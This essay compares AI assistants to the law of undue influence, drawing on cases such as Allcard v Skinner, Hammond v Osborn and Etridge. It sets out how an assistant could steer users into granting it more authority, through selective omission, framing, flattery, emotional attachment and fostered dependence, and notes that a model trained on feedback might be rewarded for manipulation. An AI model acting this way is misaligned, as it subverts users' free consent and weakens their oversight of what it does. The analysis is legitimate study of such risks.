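# Undue influence and AI systems that help persuade people to give them more authority

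## What undue influence is and how the question arises for AI

A person relies on an AI assistant to answer letters and keep track of bills. The assistant recommends that the person let it send the letters and pay the bills without asking first, and the person agrees. Did the person agree freely, given that the advice came from the system that would gain authority?

Courts have dealt with the human version of this problem for centuries under the doctrine of undue influence. Influence is undue when the law does not accept the consent it produces as the free expression of the grantor's will. Someone who consented under undue influence can ask a court to set aside the resulting gift or contract. The cases involve parents and children, solicitors and clients, and husbands and wives. Judges developed the doctrine for dealings between people, so applying it to AI is an argument by analogy.

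The person in the example is a principal, meaning a person or organisation on whose behalf a human or AI agent acts. The permission is a grant, meaning any act that gives another party property, powers or authority. The recipient is whoever receives them.

### Equity and the making of an intention

Equity is the body of rules that the English Court of Chancery developed to supplement the common law, and courts in England, the United States and elsewhere still apply it. The common law released people from agreements they had made under duress, but at first it counted only the more blatant kinds of physical coercion. In the leading modern case, the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), Lord Nicholls described how equity went further. Even when a person had intended a transaction, judges began to ask, in Lord Eldon's words of 1807, "how the intention was produced". A court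 may therefore set aside a document that the grantor read and meant to sign, because of what led up to the signature.

Influence is undue under Lord Nicholls's test when the resulting consent "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will". He thought a more precise definition was impossible because people acquire and use influence in too many different ways. The test leaves much to a judge's sense of fairness, which helps explain why lawyers argue about undue influence largely by comparing cases.

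Some cases involve open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. Others involve a relationship in which one person has gained influence over another and takes unfair advantage of it, sometimes without any apparent pressure. If a daughter has always left money matters to her father, she may agree to a transaction simply because he proposes it. The House of Lords gave the example of Bainbrigge v Browne (1881), in which an impoverished father persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge their future shares of family property for his mortgage debts.

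A claimant proves actual undue influence with direct evidence of improper pressure or persuasion. Without such evidence, the claimant may be able to rely on the rebuttable presumption of undue influence, which arises when the grantor trusted the recipient and made a grant that ordinary motives do not readily explain.

A grant obtained by undue influence is voidable, which means it is valid until the person entitled to undo it does so. The California Civil Code, in *Chapter 3. Consent* (2010), has the same rule for contracts. Consent that is not free is not absolutely void, but the parties may rescind (cancel) it or ratify it by a later consent. Open Casebook's *Defenses*, a set of teaching materials on contract law, explains that a victim of threats may ask a court to cancel the contract or choose to keep it.

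Courts still apply the doctrine. When the claimant in the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025) began a relationship in 2011, she was emotionally vulnerable but financially independent, with a mortgage-free home and substantial savings. Her partner persuaded her to exchange both for a property he was building. In 2013 the couple remortgaged it for £384,000, partly, as the bank understood it, to clear his car loan and credit card. The trial judge found that she had agreed to the remortgage under his undue influence. She won her appeal, which concerned what the bank should have done about that risk.

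### Duress, fraud and incapacity

Suppose a mother signs her house over to her son. If she signs because he threatened to hurt her, the ground for undoing the transfer is duress. If she signs because he told her the paper was an insurance form, the ground is fraud or misrepresentation. If dementia prevents her from keeping the terms in mind long enough to weigh them, the ground is lack of capacity. But suppose he has managed her money for ten years, tells her truthfully what the paper is and says the transfer is sensible, and she signs because she does what he suggests. He has not threatened her or lied to her, and she has capacity, so undue influence may be the only ground left.

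Duress depends on a threat or similar pressure. In *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), the UK Supreme Court required illegitimate pressure that caused the claimant to make the contract; for economic duress, the claimant must also have had no reasonable alternative. Hard bargaining against a dependent party does not meet that standard. The claimant was a travel agent that depended almost entirely on selling one airline's tickets. The airline cut its fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice to end their arrangement. The agent gave up its claims to unpaid commission to stay in business, but it later lost the case. Judges once treated a threat to exploit knowledge of a crime committed by the claimant or someone close to them as undue influence, but they now treat it as duress.

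Fraud depends on what the recipient says or hides. Under the California Civil Code, it includes making false statements, making promises the speaker does not mean to keep, and suppressing a known truth, in order to deceive the other party or bring about the contract. An adviser who says only true things can therefore still commit fraud by hiding other facts.

Incapacity concerns the grantor's own mind. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, people lack capacity in a matter if they cannot decide it because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, even a temporary one. Section 3 treats people as unable to decide if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, or use or weigh it. Someone who can do all of these things can still be unduly influenced. Lord Nicholls pointed out in the House of Lords that a person may fully understand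 a substantial gift and its implications and still be acting under the influence of another.

In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the California Court of Appeal tested one set of facts against most of these grounds. Donald Odorizzi was an elementary school teacher whom police arrested in June 1964 on criminal charges of homosexual activity. By his account, he had just been questioned and booked and had not slept for forty hours when the district superintendent and his school's principal came to his apartment. They told him that they had his best interests at heart, that he should resign immediately and that there was no time to consult a lawyer. They said the district would dismiss him and publicise the proceedings if he refused, but would keep the arrest quiet if he resigned, so that he could find teaching work elsewhere. He signed the resignation. The criminal charges were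 dismissed in July, but the district refused to take him back.

The judges found no duress, because a threat of legal action is unlawful only if the person making it knows that the claim is false, and the officials had a duty to begin dismissal proceedings. They found no fraud, because Odorizzi had not alleged that the officials knew their statements were false, and no mistake, because both sides knew the facts. That left undue influence, which the court described as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". Undue influence requires no false statement, and the persuaded person's weakness can fall well short of incapacity; emotional anguish or poor physical condition may be enough. The court ruled before any trial, so it established only that Odorizzi's allegations, if true, would let him cancel his resignation.

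The court also listed common signs of excessive persuasion, including an unusual time or place, insistence on finishing at once, several persuaders against one person, and the absence of outside advisers. The time and place are weak evidence when the persuader is an AI assistant, because people routinely consult one at midnight and at home. But a claim that there is no time to ask anyone else would be as troubling from an assistant as it was from a superintendent.

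FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, in the text it gives as current in January 2026, still lists duress, menace (a threat of duress or injury), fraud, undue influence and mistake as the causes that make apparent consent neither real nor free. The 2010 text of the California Civil Code adds that a cause counts only if the person would not have consented without it. Under that rule, a user who would have turned on automatic payments anyway has no complaint, even if the recommendation to do so was manipulative.

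### What authority an AI system can receive

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. Such a system can do little until someone gives it authority. The simplest form of authority is a software permission, such as access to a mailbox or the right to delete files and run programs, which a user usually grants by clicking a button. Spending powers let the system pay from a person's card or a company's account, with or without a limit.

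An organisation can also let a system make decisions without review, as when an insurer allows it to settle claims that a clerk used to check. This authority may never be granted in writing. The clerk may approve so many recommendations in a row that he stops checking them, which leaves the system deciding the claims. The largest form of authority is public power. A ministry might let a system rule on benefit applications, or a government might give one an ongoing role in making policy.

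The older cases mostly concern houses, money and debts. Authority given to software is different because a user can often withdraw it in seconds, without going to court. It is harder to reverse what the system has already done, such as sending a payment or a letter that the other side may have relied on. Grants of public power raise a further difficulty, because the official who makes them acts for people who never spoke to the system.

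The recipient is also less obvious. The assistant exercises the new authority, but courts do not treat an AI system as a person who can own property or be sued. The developer, which made the model, or the deployer, which offers it to users in a product, may gain from the grant through fees, data or heavier use. Gabriel and colleagues include all of these possibilities in their account of manipulation, in which the lopsided outcome may favour the AI, its designers or a third party.

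### How a system can shape the decision to trust it

Advice is the most direct channel for this influence. When a user asks how to save time, an assistant may answer that it could handle the inbox alone. People tend to believe speakers who seem trustworthy and expert, and Gabriel and colleagues expect the same to hold for assistants. They think users are likely to overestimate what assistants know because assistants command many subjects and styles. They also cite research on voice assistants in which human-like fluency made an assistant seem more intelligent and competent, and so made people more likely to entrust it with more tasks, though fluent speech is poor evidence that an assistant can do a task such as paying bills well. Their book-length analysis, from April 2024, is mostly conceptual. It describes what such systems could do to their users but does not establish how often they do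 it.

An assistant also chooses what to mention. It may describe the hours the user would save but leave out last month's mistaken payment, or a cheaper tool that needs less access. Gabriel and colleagues describe a fitness assistant whose claim to optimise for the user's health is true but incomplete, because it does so only alongside, or in the service of, keeping the user engaged.

Framing depends on wording and order. "Let me take this off your hands" and "stop checking my payments" can describe the same setting. A dialogue box with the broader permission already ticked has a similar effect without any argument.

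Emotional rapport influences people more slowly. Gabriel and colleagues review research in which some voice-assistant users who felt familiarity and affinity with their device were reluctant to exchange it for an equally capable one. They argue that such attachment gives an AI system, and by extension its creators, considerable influence over what a user thinks and feels. Flattery and guilt-tripping then become possible, and refusing the system a permission can start to feel like slighting a friend.

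An AI system can also gain authority through dependence. A person who hands over tasks gets less practice at them and becomes less able to check the work, which makes each new grant of authority look more reasonable than the last. Gabriel and colleagues warn that people who rely heavily on assistants may end up entrusting important life choices to them. Of all the channels, this one is closest to the relationship cases in equity, where one person had long looked after another's affairs and hardly needed to persuade them.

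Influence through these channels is often harmless or useful. Gabriel and colleagues regard rational persuasion, which works by giving reasons, as generally unproblematic, and an assistant that has paid two hundred bills correctly can offer a good reason to let it pay the next one unsupervised. But a single conversation can contain a sound reason, a compliment and an omission, and the user may be unable to tell which one persuaded them.

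### Systems that do what their principals want

An assistant that follows its principal's wishes can still gain authority improperly, because its advice can shape those wishes. A user who begins by wanting to approve every payment may, after months of the assistant's advice on the subject, want to approve none. The assistant has obeyed the user throughout and never acted without permission, but this does not answer Lord Eldon's question, which was about where the user's intention came from.

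This can happen even if nobody designs a system to seek authority. According to Gabriel and colleagues, manipulation can arise from a badly specified objective, from personalisation that builds trust, or from features meant to keep people engaged. Developers often train models on human feedback, and a poorly aligned model may earn more reward by manipulating its user than by serving that user honestly. The same researchers doubt that AI assistants can literally intend to cause a false belief. The lack of such intent would be a serious obstacle to a claim of fraud, but it seems a smaller one for undue influence in a relationship of trust, where a court can act without evidence of overt persuasion. Still, the judges in those cases were describing someone who betrays a trust by preferring his own interests, and it is uncertain how much of that description fits a system that may have no interests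 of its own.

Even with full records, it would be hard to tell whether a person gave an AI system more authority because it had earned their trust or because it had improperly influenced them. Gabriel and colleagues observe that when a system continuously optimises for something such as engagement, it becomes hard to tell whether it is learning the user's preferences or steering them. Either way, it gets better at predicting what the user will want. A person who has worked with a competent assistant for a year also has good reason to trust it more than on the first day, so they would probably have granted it more permissions whether or not anything improper had happened.

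## Grants to managers and a religious superior: Huguenin, Allcard and Goldsworthy

In several leading cases on undue influence, the recipient had earned the grantor's trust before the disputed grant. One had managed a widow's property, another had run a farm without pay, and a third had cooked for a frail neighbour. Their service helped explain the grant, but it also gave them the influence that made judges suspicious of it.

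### The clergyman who managed a widow's property

Lord Eldon's remark about how an intention "was produced" comes from Huguenin v Baseley, which he decided as Lord Chancellor in 1807. A widow had signed deeds that settled property on a clergyman and also benefited his wife and children. Lord Justice Lindley said eighty years later that the clergyman had gained considerable spiritual influence over the widow, and that she had also entrusted him with managing her property. *Undue Influence Remedies*, on legalguide.ie, reproduces Lindley's judgment at length.

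Lord Eldon set the settlement aside, though he was prepared to assume that she knew what she was giving and wanted to give it. He was concerned with whether "all that care and providence was placed round her" that her advisers owed her because of their position. If she had wanted to settle the same property on a stranger, a competent manager would have asked what she would live on and whether she might one day want the property back. Her manager still owed her those questions when he stood to gain himself, but he now had a reason not to ask them.

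Lindley said that Lord Eldon's words apply only where the recipient had a duty to advise the donor and take care of her, as in Huguenin and the cases that followed it. An AI assistant that has handled someone's bills for a year resembles the clergyman more than a chatbot consulted once about a train ticket does. The resemblance does not settle whether the company behind the assistant has taken on a duty like his.

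### Innocent people who receive the property

The clergyman's side argued that even if he could not keep the gift, the court should not deprive his children of its benefit. Lord Eldon disagreed, saying he would regret any doubt that a court of equity could take from third persons the benefits they had gained through someone else's undue influence.

Ridge (2023), in *The Liability of Third Party Volunteers for Undue Influence*, traces the rule to Bridgeman v Green. Henry Bridgeman had given away £5,000 under the influence of his servant, George Green. Green received £2,600, his wife £400, his brother £1,000, and a lawyer £1,000, supposedly in trust for the lawyer's son. In 1755 Lord Hardwicke ordered the whole sum returned. When the case came back two years later, nobody claimed that Green's wife or brother had influenced Bridgeman. Lord Wilmot held that they still had to repay the money,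 because anyone who received a gift through a corrupt channel had to return it, "[l]et the hand receiving it be ever so chaste".

The judges' main reason was practical. Lord Hardwicke and Lord Eldon thought courts would hardly ever catch a fraud if a man could escape the doctrine by steering the gift to his relatives. Ridge adds that setting the gift aside was the only remedy, so the grantor could not sue the influencer for what his relatives now held. She also finds in the early cases an assumption that a family shares its wealth, so that a gift to the wife is in effect a gift to the husband. That assumption explains much less when the recipient is a stranger to the influencer.

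Courts applied the same principle to people who later received the property. In Charter v Trevelyan, a steward secretly bought land from his employer for less than it was worth. The fraud was discovered many years afterwards, and the steward's son, who had inherited the land, had to give it back.

A buyer who gives value for the property and has no notice of the undue influence can keep it, but someone who gave nothing for it, whom lawyers call a volunteer, must give it back even if he is innocent. Ridge points out that modern judges often blur this difference. Most of the recent disputes involve banks that lent money relying on a wife's guarantee. In one of them, Barclays Bank v O'Brien, Lord Browne-Wilkinson wrote as if every third party's liability depended on notice, which Ridge regards as misleading. Courts have rarely applied the older rule about volunteers in recent times, but none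 has rejected it.

The English Court of Appeal dealt with a related point in *Naidoo and Another v Naidu and Others* (2000). The doctrine of undue influence can apply even if the trusted person sought no benefit for himself, and even if someone else first proposed the transaction, because the wrong is the abuse of trust.

These rules suit cases where an AI assistant persuades a user and a company benefits. By analogy, the company could not keep a pure gift just because none of its staff knew what the assistant had told the user. But a company that supplies a paid service has given value, so it would claim the protection that buyers get. The user might reply that the company is hardly an outsider to its own product's conversations.

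### Gifts under a vow of obedience

The grantor in Allcard v Skinner was the daughter of a wealthy merchant. According to Allen's chapter on the case, *Allcard v Skinner*, her priest introduced her to an Anglican sisterhood called the Sisters of the Poor in 1868. She inherited property from her father the same year. She formally joined in 1870, and on becoming a full member she vowed poverty and promised obedience to the lady superior, later the defendant in the lawsuit.

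A rule of the sisterhood forbade members to seek advice from outsiders ("externs") without the superior's permission. The superior also saw all letters to the sisters. As Miss Allcard's inheritance came in, her brother sent her cheques and transfers of railway stock, and she endorsed the cheques and handed everything over. She made the largest gifts between 1871 and 1874. Most of the money paid for a hospital the sisterhood was building, in which she took great interest.

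Miss Allcard left the sisterhood in 1879 to join the Roman Catholic Church and sued in 1885. Her counsel argued that life there had replaced her will with the superior's, and that the gifts could stand only if she had received competent independent legal advice. The superior's counsel answered that the case was nothing like Huguenin, because the superior had taken nothing for herself. They also argued that Miss Allcard had heard her brother's advice and had waited far too long to complain.

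Mr Justice Kekewich rejected her claim at trial. He gave most weight to the period when she first learned of the sisterhood and its vows, and he found that she had acted with "intelligent intention" and after advice from her brother, a practising barrister. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that the evidence showed she was unusually intelligent. Her gifts came to nearly £8,500, but on appeal she asked only for two holdings of railway stock, £500 and £1,171, still in the superior's name.

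All three appeal judges thought she could have set the gifts aside when she left. Lord Justice Cotton said Kekewich had considered the wrong moment. Her early promise to give everything to the sisterhood was not legally binding, so the court had to ask how free she was in 1874, when she transferred the stock. Lord Justice Bowen agreed that her original intention was relevant but not decisive. An AI user's first decision may likewise be a poor guide to later ones. Someone who chose an assistant after careful comparison in January may be in a very different position by December, when it recommends that she give it control of her savings.

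Lindley found the case hard. He found no deception in the evidence, no private gain and no pressure except from the vows and rules, which Allcard had accepted willingly. He thought she had given her property away "as a matter of course, and without seriously thinking of the consequences to herself".

Lindley therefore asked whether the doctrine exists to save people from their own folly or from being victimised by others, and he chose the second purpose. Courts had never undone gifts because the donor was foolish or imprudent, and he thought that doing so would encourage recklessness. The law also does not protect an enthusiast from her own enthusiasm, unless someone else's undue influence produced it.

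The rule against consulting outsiders was decisive for Lindley, although Miss Allcard was an enthusiast and he had found nobody who set out to victimise her, which counted against her under those principles. An independent person could have told her that her promise was not legally binding, that her vows had no legal force and that she would not get the property back if she left. Nobody could say what she would have done with that information, because she never had the chance to consider it. Lindley held that the gifts could not stand without proof that she could have obtained independent advice and knew she could. He doubted that even this would have been enough unless she had also been free to follow the advice.

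The distinction between folly and victimisation is therefore not entirely clear. Lindley acquitted the superior of any unfair conduct but still treated Miss Allcard as someone the court had to protect, because she had accepted a rule that a less scrupulous superior could easily have abused. An AI assistant cannot forbid its user to ask a friend for advice. A user who has stopped asking anyone else may still lack outside advice, but nobody has imposed this on her, so on Lindley's reasoning her case would be much weaker than Miss Allcard's.

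Lindley also considered the size of the gift. A small gift to a trusted person stands unless there is some proof that the recipient used his influence. If the gift is too large to be explained by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives, the recipient must justify it. Lindley suggested that courts might also distinguish gifts of income from gifts of capital. Giving an assistant authority over one month's grocery budget roughly corresponds to a gift of income, while giving it authority over a pension fund is closer to a gift of capital.

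Bowen reached the same result by separating the donor's rights from the recipient's duties. Miss Allcard was a free agent with every right to give her property away, however strong her religious feelings. But the superior could not in good conscience keep it unless Miss Allcard had been able to get outside advice. Bowen called this requirement "a fetter placed upon the conscience of the recipient". He imposed it even though he found no selfishness in the superior.

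### Why Miss Allcard still lost

Allcard made her claim six years after she left. The vow and the rule about outsiders no longer bound her during that time, so she could consult anyone. She had also thought about the money, and The Spectator reported that her first Catholic director dissuaded her from reclaiming it. Lindley and Bowen held that she had, in effect, chosen to let the gifts stand, and they dismissed the appeal. Cotton dissented and would have given her the stock.

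Lawyers use several names for this kind of defence. Laches is unreasonable delay in asking a court of equity for help. Acquiescence, as Lord Justice Nourse later defined it, means standing by in a way that leads the other party to believe that one has accepted the wrong. Affirmation is the grantor's choice to let the grant stand once free of the influence. The majority's reasoning in Allcard draws on all three, but it is persuasive because Miss Allcard had been free for six years and knew what she had given. If she had spent those years inside the sisterhood, the court could have inferred little about her wishes from the delay.

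Cotton also answered an argument that returning the property would harm the sisterhood's charitable work. He thought it would be worse to keep people in such a society "by the pressure of loss of property" when they no longer wished to belong. Users of an AI assistant can face a milder form of that pressure if they would lose years of records and settings by leaving.

### The farmer and his volunteer manager

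The manager in Goldsworthy v Brickell argued that the presumption needs something like the obedience Miss Allcard had promised. The headings of the official report, ICLR's *Goldsworthy v. Brickell and Another* (1986), describe an elderly farmer who depended on a volunteer manager and granted him a tenancy on terms that disadvantaged the farmer. The farmer also made the manager his partner, and the manager later bought him out. According to Swarbrick's *Undue Influence* (2019), a digest of cases, the farmer later reconciled with his only son, who had once been closely involved in the farm. He gave the son a general power to act for him, and the son went to court to undo the transactions.

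The manager's counsel said that the farmer's side had alleged dishonest persuasion from the start and so had to prove dishonesty, or at least a conscious abuse of power. He said that it also had to prove that the manager dominated the farmer, and that the trial judge's findings about the farmer's condition and character ruled this out. He also denied that the terms were manifestly and unfairly disadvantageous.

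Nourse thought that the arguments about dishonesty and domination rested on misconceptions. The presumption depends on a confidential relationship, in which one party trusts another so much that public policy requires the trusted party to show that he has not betrayed or abused that trust. He may advise the grantor, manage his affairs or look after his everyday needs, but his position must enable him to influence the grantor into the transaction. A stubborn, clear-headed farmer can be in such a relationship if he leaves the accounts and paperwork to someone else and accepts what that person tells him about them.

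The grantor does not have to prove dishonesty, for a similar reason. Courts presume undue influence because the grantor often cannot prove what happened between two people who saw each other every day. To prove a dishonest act, he would need that same evidence. Nourse said that where a confidential relationship exists, actual undue influence "need not be proved and may never have occurred".

He also explained that influence may exist from the first month of the relationship, but courts presume it was undue only once the grantor makes a grant that ordinary motives do not explain. The manager could therefore have run the farm for years, and shaped every decision about it, without having to explain himself until he was granted the tenancy. An assistant that sorts a user's mail and suggests replies may likewise have great influence without giving anyone cause for complaint, until the user gives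 it something out of proportion to that work.

The court then considered whether the farmer had affirmed the grant or otherwise lost the right to cancel it. The judges did not think it was enough that he had lived with the arrangement. Lord Justice Parker said that a transaction produced by undue influence can be upheld only if it would be inequitable to let the influenced party set it aside, whatever legal label the recipient relies on. This depends partly on what happened to the recipient afterwards, for instance whether the grantor's conduct led him to believe that the matter was closed. The court set the tenancy aside.

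This makes a grantor's passive acceptance weak evidence of affirmation when the relationship has not changed. A user who leaves automatic payments on for two years, while the assistant that recommended them keeps handling her accounts, has not clearly affirmed the arrangement. Switching them off, going through the statements with her sister and then switching them back on looks much more like a free choice to let it stand.

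### An aunt gives up her trusteeship

The grants in these cases transferred property or rights over it, whereas *Daniel v Drew* (Court of Appeal, 2005) concerned the office of trustee. An 85-year-old woman was a trustee of a family farm, so she shared legal control of it for the benefit of others. She had already assigned her own interest to her son, who fell out with her nephew over repairs and the rent the farm should pay to the trust.

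The nephew contrived a visit to his aunt, threatened her with court proceedings and persuaded her to sign there and then a form resigning as trustee. The form was invalid because it was not a deed. He got into the house again and had her sign a deed whose contents he misrepresented. She won at trial and the nephew appealed.

Lord Justice Ward treated the case as one of actual undue influence because there was direct evidence of what the nephew had done. He said a donor "may be led but she must not be driven". The nephew had threatened something lawful in itself, and the court accepted that such a threat can amount to undue influence in appropriate circumstances. Similarly, in Odorizzi, the officials' threat to start dismissal proceedings was not duress but could still form part of an undue influence claim.

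Ward added that in a presumed case the complaint is more about an omission, the failure to make sure independent advice was available to the donor.

The aunt had already assigned her interest, so by resigning she lost little more than a say in how others ran the farm. A manager who stops reviewing an AI system's decisions similarly loses no property, but she gives up a role in which she could have objected on behalf of other people. *Daniel v Drew* supports the view that the surrender of such a role can be set aside for undue influence. It offers less support where nobody threatened or misled the person who gave up the role.

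### A kind neighbour and £297,005

In *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), the England and Wales Court of Appeal considered whether a recipient can lose a grant despite meaning well. Dennis Pritler was a retired teacher in his seventies who lived alone in Essex. Around Easter 1998 a neighbour, Susan Osborn, found him in distress, holding on to railings outside a supermarket, and helped him home. She began shopping for him and visiting him. That summer she found him collapsed in his kitchen after an accident, and when he came home from hospital in October she took responsibility for two of his meals each day. At a care coordinator's suggestion, he authorised her to draw on his current account. She used it for his bills and food, and nobody later complained about how she did so.

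Pritler told Osborn several times that he would like her to have his savings. She politely said nothing. In September 1999, on the day he went back into hospital, he told her where to find the papers for his investments and asked her to cash them all in and keep the money. Her son, a former bank branch manager, helped her. The investments produced £297,005, almost 92% of Pritler's liquid assets. He kept his house, about £27,000 in cash and a net income of about £14,000 a year, but cashing in the investments had exposed him to a tax bill of nearly £50,000. Osborn never told him how much the investments had produced or discussed the tax with him.

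He died that November without a will, and a cousin sued on behalf of his estate. The trial judge found Osborn an essentially truthful witness, with some exceptions. He accepted that the idea was entirely Pritler's, that Pritler had thought about it for almost a year, and that he acted because he was fond of her, knew she was unhappy in her marriage and wanted her to be able to set up on her own. The judge upheld the gift.

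The appeal judges reversed the trial judge. Osborn's side had conceded that the relationship and the size of the gift raised the presumption, so the only issue was whether she had rebutted it. Sir Martin Nourse, who had also sat in Goldsworthy, asked whether Pritler made the gift "only after full, free and informed thought about it". Pritler had not, because he knew neither the size of the gift nor what it would do to his finances. Osborn said that she still regarded the money as his and would never have left him in need. But she had not promised him this when he made the gift, so it could not have influenced his decision.

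Her counsel mainly argued that a recipient rebuts the presumption by showing that her conduct was unimpeachable. Nourse held that good conduct would not be enough, because the court's intervention does not depend on wrongdoing by the recipient. Public policy requires positive proof that nobody abused the donor's trust. Nor did he think her conduct was beyond reproach. After Pritler's death she had told his family's solicitors that she had no papers and knew of no investments. The trial judge had accepted that she did so out of fear of her husband, but Nourse still considered it an attempted cover-up.

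Lord Justice Ward ruled against Osborn although he was willing to assume that she had done nothing reprehensible. He quoted the textbook *Snell's Equity*: "The problem is not lack of understanding but lack of independence." He thought most of the trial judge's points showed only that Pritler knew what he was doing and that Osborn had not pressed him. He also thought the gift was wholly out of proportion to her kindness, and that its size was a reason to worry more about her influence on him.

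Part of this reasoning is open to criticism. Pritler had few close ties to his relatives, and a lonely man may rationally value the person who feeds him more than a court thinks he should. If a gift counts against its recipient because a court finds it too generous, donors with unusual affections will find it harder to make gifts that courts uphold. Nourse's reasoning mostly avoids this problem because it rests on figures that Osborn knew or could easily have obtained, and that Pritler never heard.

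A well-meaning recipient can therefore lose the grant. Osborn's son, who admitted that he was "acting for my mum" and had not thought it his job to suggest advice, also had to return what he had received. In *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, reported in Estates Gazette, a later court applied the Hammond decision and added that a solicitor's involvement does not always rebut the presumption, because the advice must actually free the donor's judgment. The closest parallel for an AI system is an assistant that never asks for more authority but carries out a user's generous instruction. On the reasoning in Hammond, if the assistant knows that the instruction will expose the user to a large cost and does not mention it, its good record and lack of selfish aims would not show that the user chose independently.

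### Impaired consent or exploitation

Osborn lost even though Ward assumed she was blameless, and the gifts to the superior were open to challenge even though Lindley had cleared her of unfair dealing. Scholars disagree about what justifies such results. Burns (2002) sets out the two main positions in *Undue Influence Inter Vivos and the Elderly*.

Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin argue that presumed undue influence is about the grantor's impaired consent. On their view, she depends so heavily on the recipient that she has lost the ability to manage her own affairs in that relationship. A court can find this without finding that the recipient did anything wrong, and independent advice matters because it tends to show that the grantor made up her own mind. Burns notes support for this view in the High Court of Australia, where Justice Deane said in Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio that undue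 influence concerns the quality of the weaker party's consent, while unconscionable dealing concerns the stronger party's conduct.

Rick Bigwood argues that the doctrine rests on exploitation by the stronger party, which he understands broadly enough to include a failure to act. A recipient who accepts a large grant from someone who relies on her, without taking steps to ensure that the grantor is acting independently, has exploited the relationship even if the grantor was eager and nobody lied. On this view, independent advice also helps to show that the recipient behaved properly.

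Parts of Allcard support each view. Cotton said that a wrongful act is not the reason courts intervene in cases of presumed influence, which supports Birks and Chin. Bowen said that Miss Allcard was perfectly free to dispose of her property and placed the restriction on the superior's conscience, which supports Bigwood. Hammond also supports both views. Ward emphasised lack of independence, which concerns Pritler's consent, but he also relied on Bowen's words about conscience. Nourse explained Lord Nicholls's statement that the recipient "preferred his own interests" as something that courts presume once the trust and the unusual grant are established, unless the recipient disproves it.

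Ridge prefers Bigwood's account, although the cases in which innocent wives and children lost their gifts might seem to decide the matter in favour of impaired consent. These relatives exploited no one, but their loss is compatible with Bigwood's account if the influencer did the exploiting and the relatives lost the property for the practical reasons that Lord Hardwicke gave. The cases show that the person who holds the property need not be at fault, but they do not settle whether somebody must be.

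Haughey (2012), in *The Fiduciary Explanation for Presumed Undue Influence*, defends another account, based on the duty of a fiduciary, such as a trustee or lawyer, to act loyally in another's interest. Haughey argues that a person who defers to another's judgment gives that person access to her decision-making for the limited purpose of serving her interests. The trusted person may not take an unauthorised benefit from that access, whatever his motive and whether or not she suffers harm. His only defence is her informed consent. This account explains more simply than Bigwood's theory why Osborn's affection did not save the gift, because a court does not have to describe Osborn's silence as exploitation.

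The choice between the theories matters most when the recipient has no guilty mind. If the doctrine protects the quality of consent, a court would not need to decide whether an AI system can intend anything, and could concentrate on how far the user had come to depend on it. But Burns observes that excessive dependence is generally harder to prove than exploitative conduct. In a survey of Australian cases, she found that even elderly claimants usually face high thresholds. A healthy adult who relies on an assistant for little besides her bills might well fail.

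If the doctrine is about exploitation, the user need not show that she had lost her independence in general, but she must identify someone who exploited her trust. A system without interests of its own is a doubtful candidate. The company that offers it is a better one, because Bigwood's version of the doctrine includes passive exploitation, and people at the company could have required the assistant to disclose the drawbacks of a grant or to suggest that the user talk to somebody else first. On Burns's reading, the House of Lords avoided a clear choice between the two approaches in Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge.

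## Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge: how the presumption works

In Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge, the House of Lords heard eight appeals together. In each, a wife had given a lender a charge over her property, usually her share of the family home, as security for the debts of her husband or his company. A charge lets the lender have the property sold if the debt goes unpaid. Seven of the wives were trying to stop lenders from taking possession, and the eighth was suing the solicitor who had advised her.

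Mrs Etridge and her husband bought a former rectory in Hampshire in 1988 for £505,000. The house was to be hers alone, but he negotiated the loans without her. She went with him to a solicitors' office and signed a charge that secured everything he owed the bank, without limit. The solicitor who witnessed her signature certified on the document that he had explained it to her, but he had given her no advice. She had not read the charge and did not know she had put up the house for her husband's debts.

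She lost. Lord Scott wrote in paragraph 221 that she had trusted her husband with the family's finances, as one would expect, but that nobody had shown that he abused her trust or bullied her. Her counsel argued that the husband's silence about the document amounted to a misrepresentation. Lord Scott answered that the silence had not given her a false belief and had made no difference, because the trial judge had found that she would have signed even after a full explanation. For the same reason, she recovered only £2 from the solicitors. The result is slightly hard to reconcile with paragraph 33, where Lord Nicholls said that a husband who makes the major financial decisions owes his wife candour and fairness.

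### From trust to an inference

The other four judges supported Lord Nicholls's opinion, so lawyers treat it as the authoritative one. In paragraph 13, he started from the ordinary rule that whoever alleges a wrong must prove it. A claimant who says she signed under undue influence has that burden throughout the trial. The presumption helps her meet that burden when she has no direct evidence of what the other party said or did.

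The claimant must first prove that she trusted the other party with her affairs, or that he had gained ascendancy over her. In paragraphs 10 and 11, Lord Nicholls declined to list every relationship in which this can happen or to choose a single word for it. Reliance, dependence, vulnerability and domination each describe some of the cases. A bank's customer does not normally have such a relationship with the bank, but in exceptional cases she may. Lord Hobhouse added in paragraph 105 that a wife may leave some decisions to her husband and make others herself. Proof that she let him choose the family's insurance would therefore be weak evidence that she relied on him when she mortgaged the house.

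She must then prove that the grant calls for explanation, meaning that the ordinary motives of people in that relationship do not readily account for it. Lord Nicholls took this test from Lord Justice Lindley's judgment in Allcard v Skinner.

Once she has proved both facts, the court may infer that the recipient abused his influence, unless he produces evidence that points the other way. Lawyers call this a shift in the evidential burden. He might show that she had reasons of her own for the grant, or that she discussed it with somebody who had no stake in it. In Bainbrigge v Browne, the case of the children who pledged their inheritance for their father's debts, the father never came to court. The children won because the judge had evidence that they were still under their father's control and knew little of business, and had no evidence to the contrary.

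Lord Nicholls compared this reasoning to *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), the principle that lets a court infer negligence from the kind of accident that happened. In both situations the court infers a fact, and the inference can be wrong. By the end of the trial the judge has heard all the evidence and must decide whether undue influence occurred.

Mrs Etridge's trial judge found that her husband had not actually influenced her unduly, but also found that there was "presumed" undue influence if the transaction was sufficiently disadvantageous. Lord Scott said in paragraph 219 that the two findings make no sense together. A judge who has heard all the evidence and concludes that there was no undue influence has found the presumption rebutted. Lord Clyde went further and doubted, in paragraph 92, whether sorting cases into "actual" and "presumed" is useful, since "actual"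 describes what happened and "presumed" describes how a claimant proves it.

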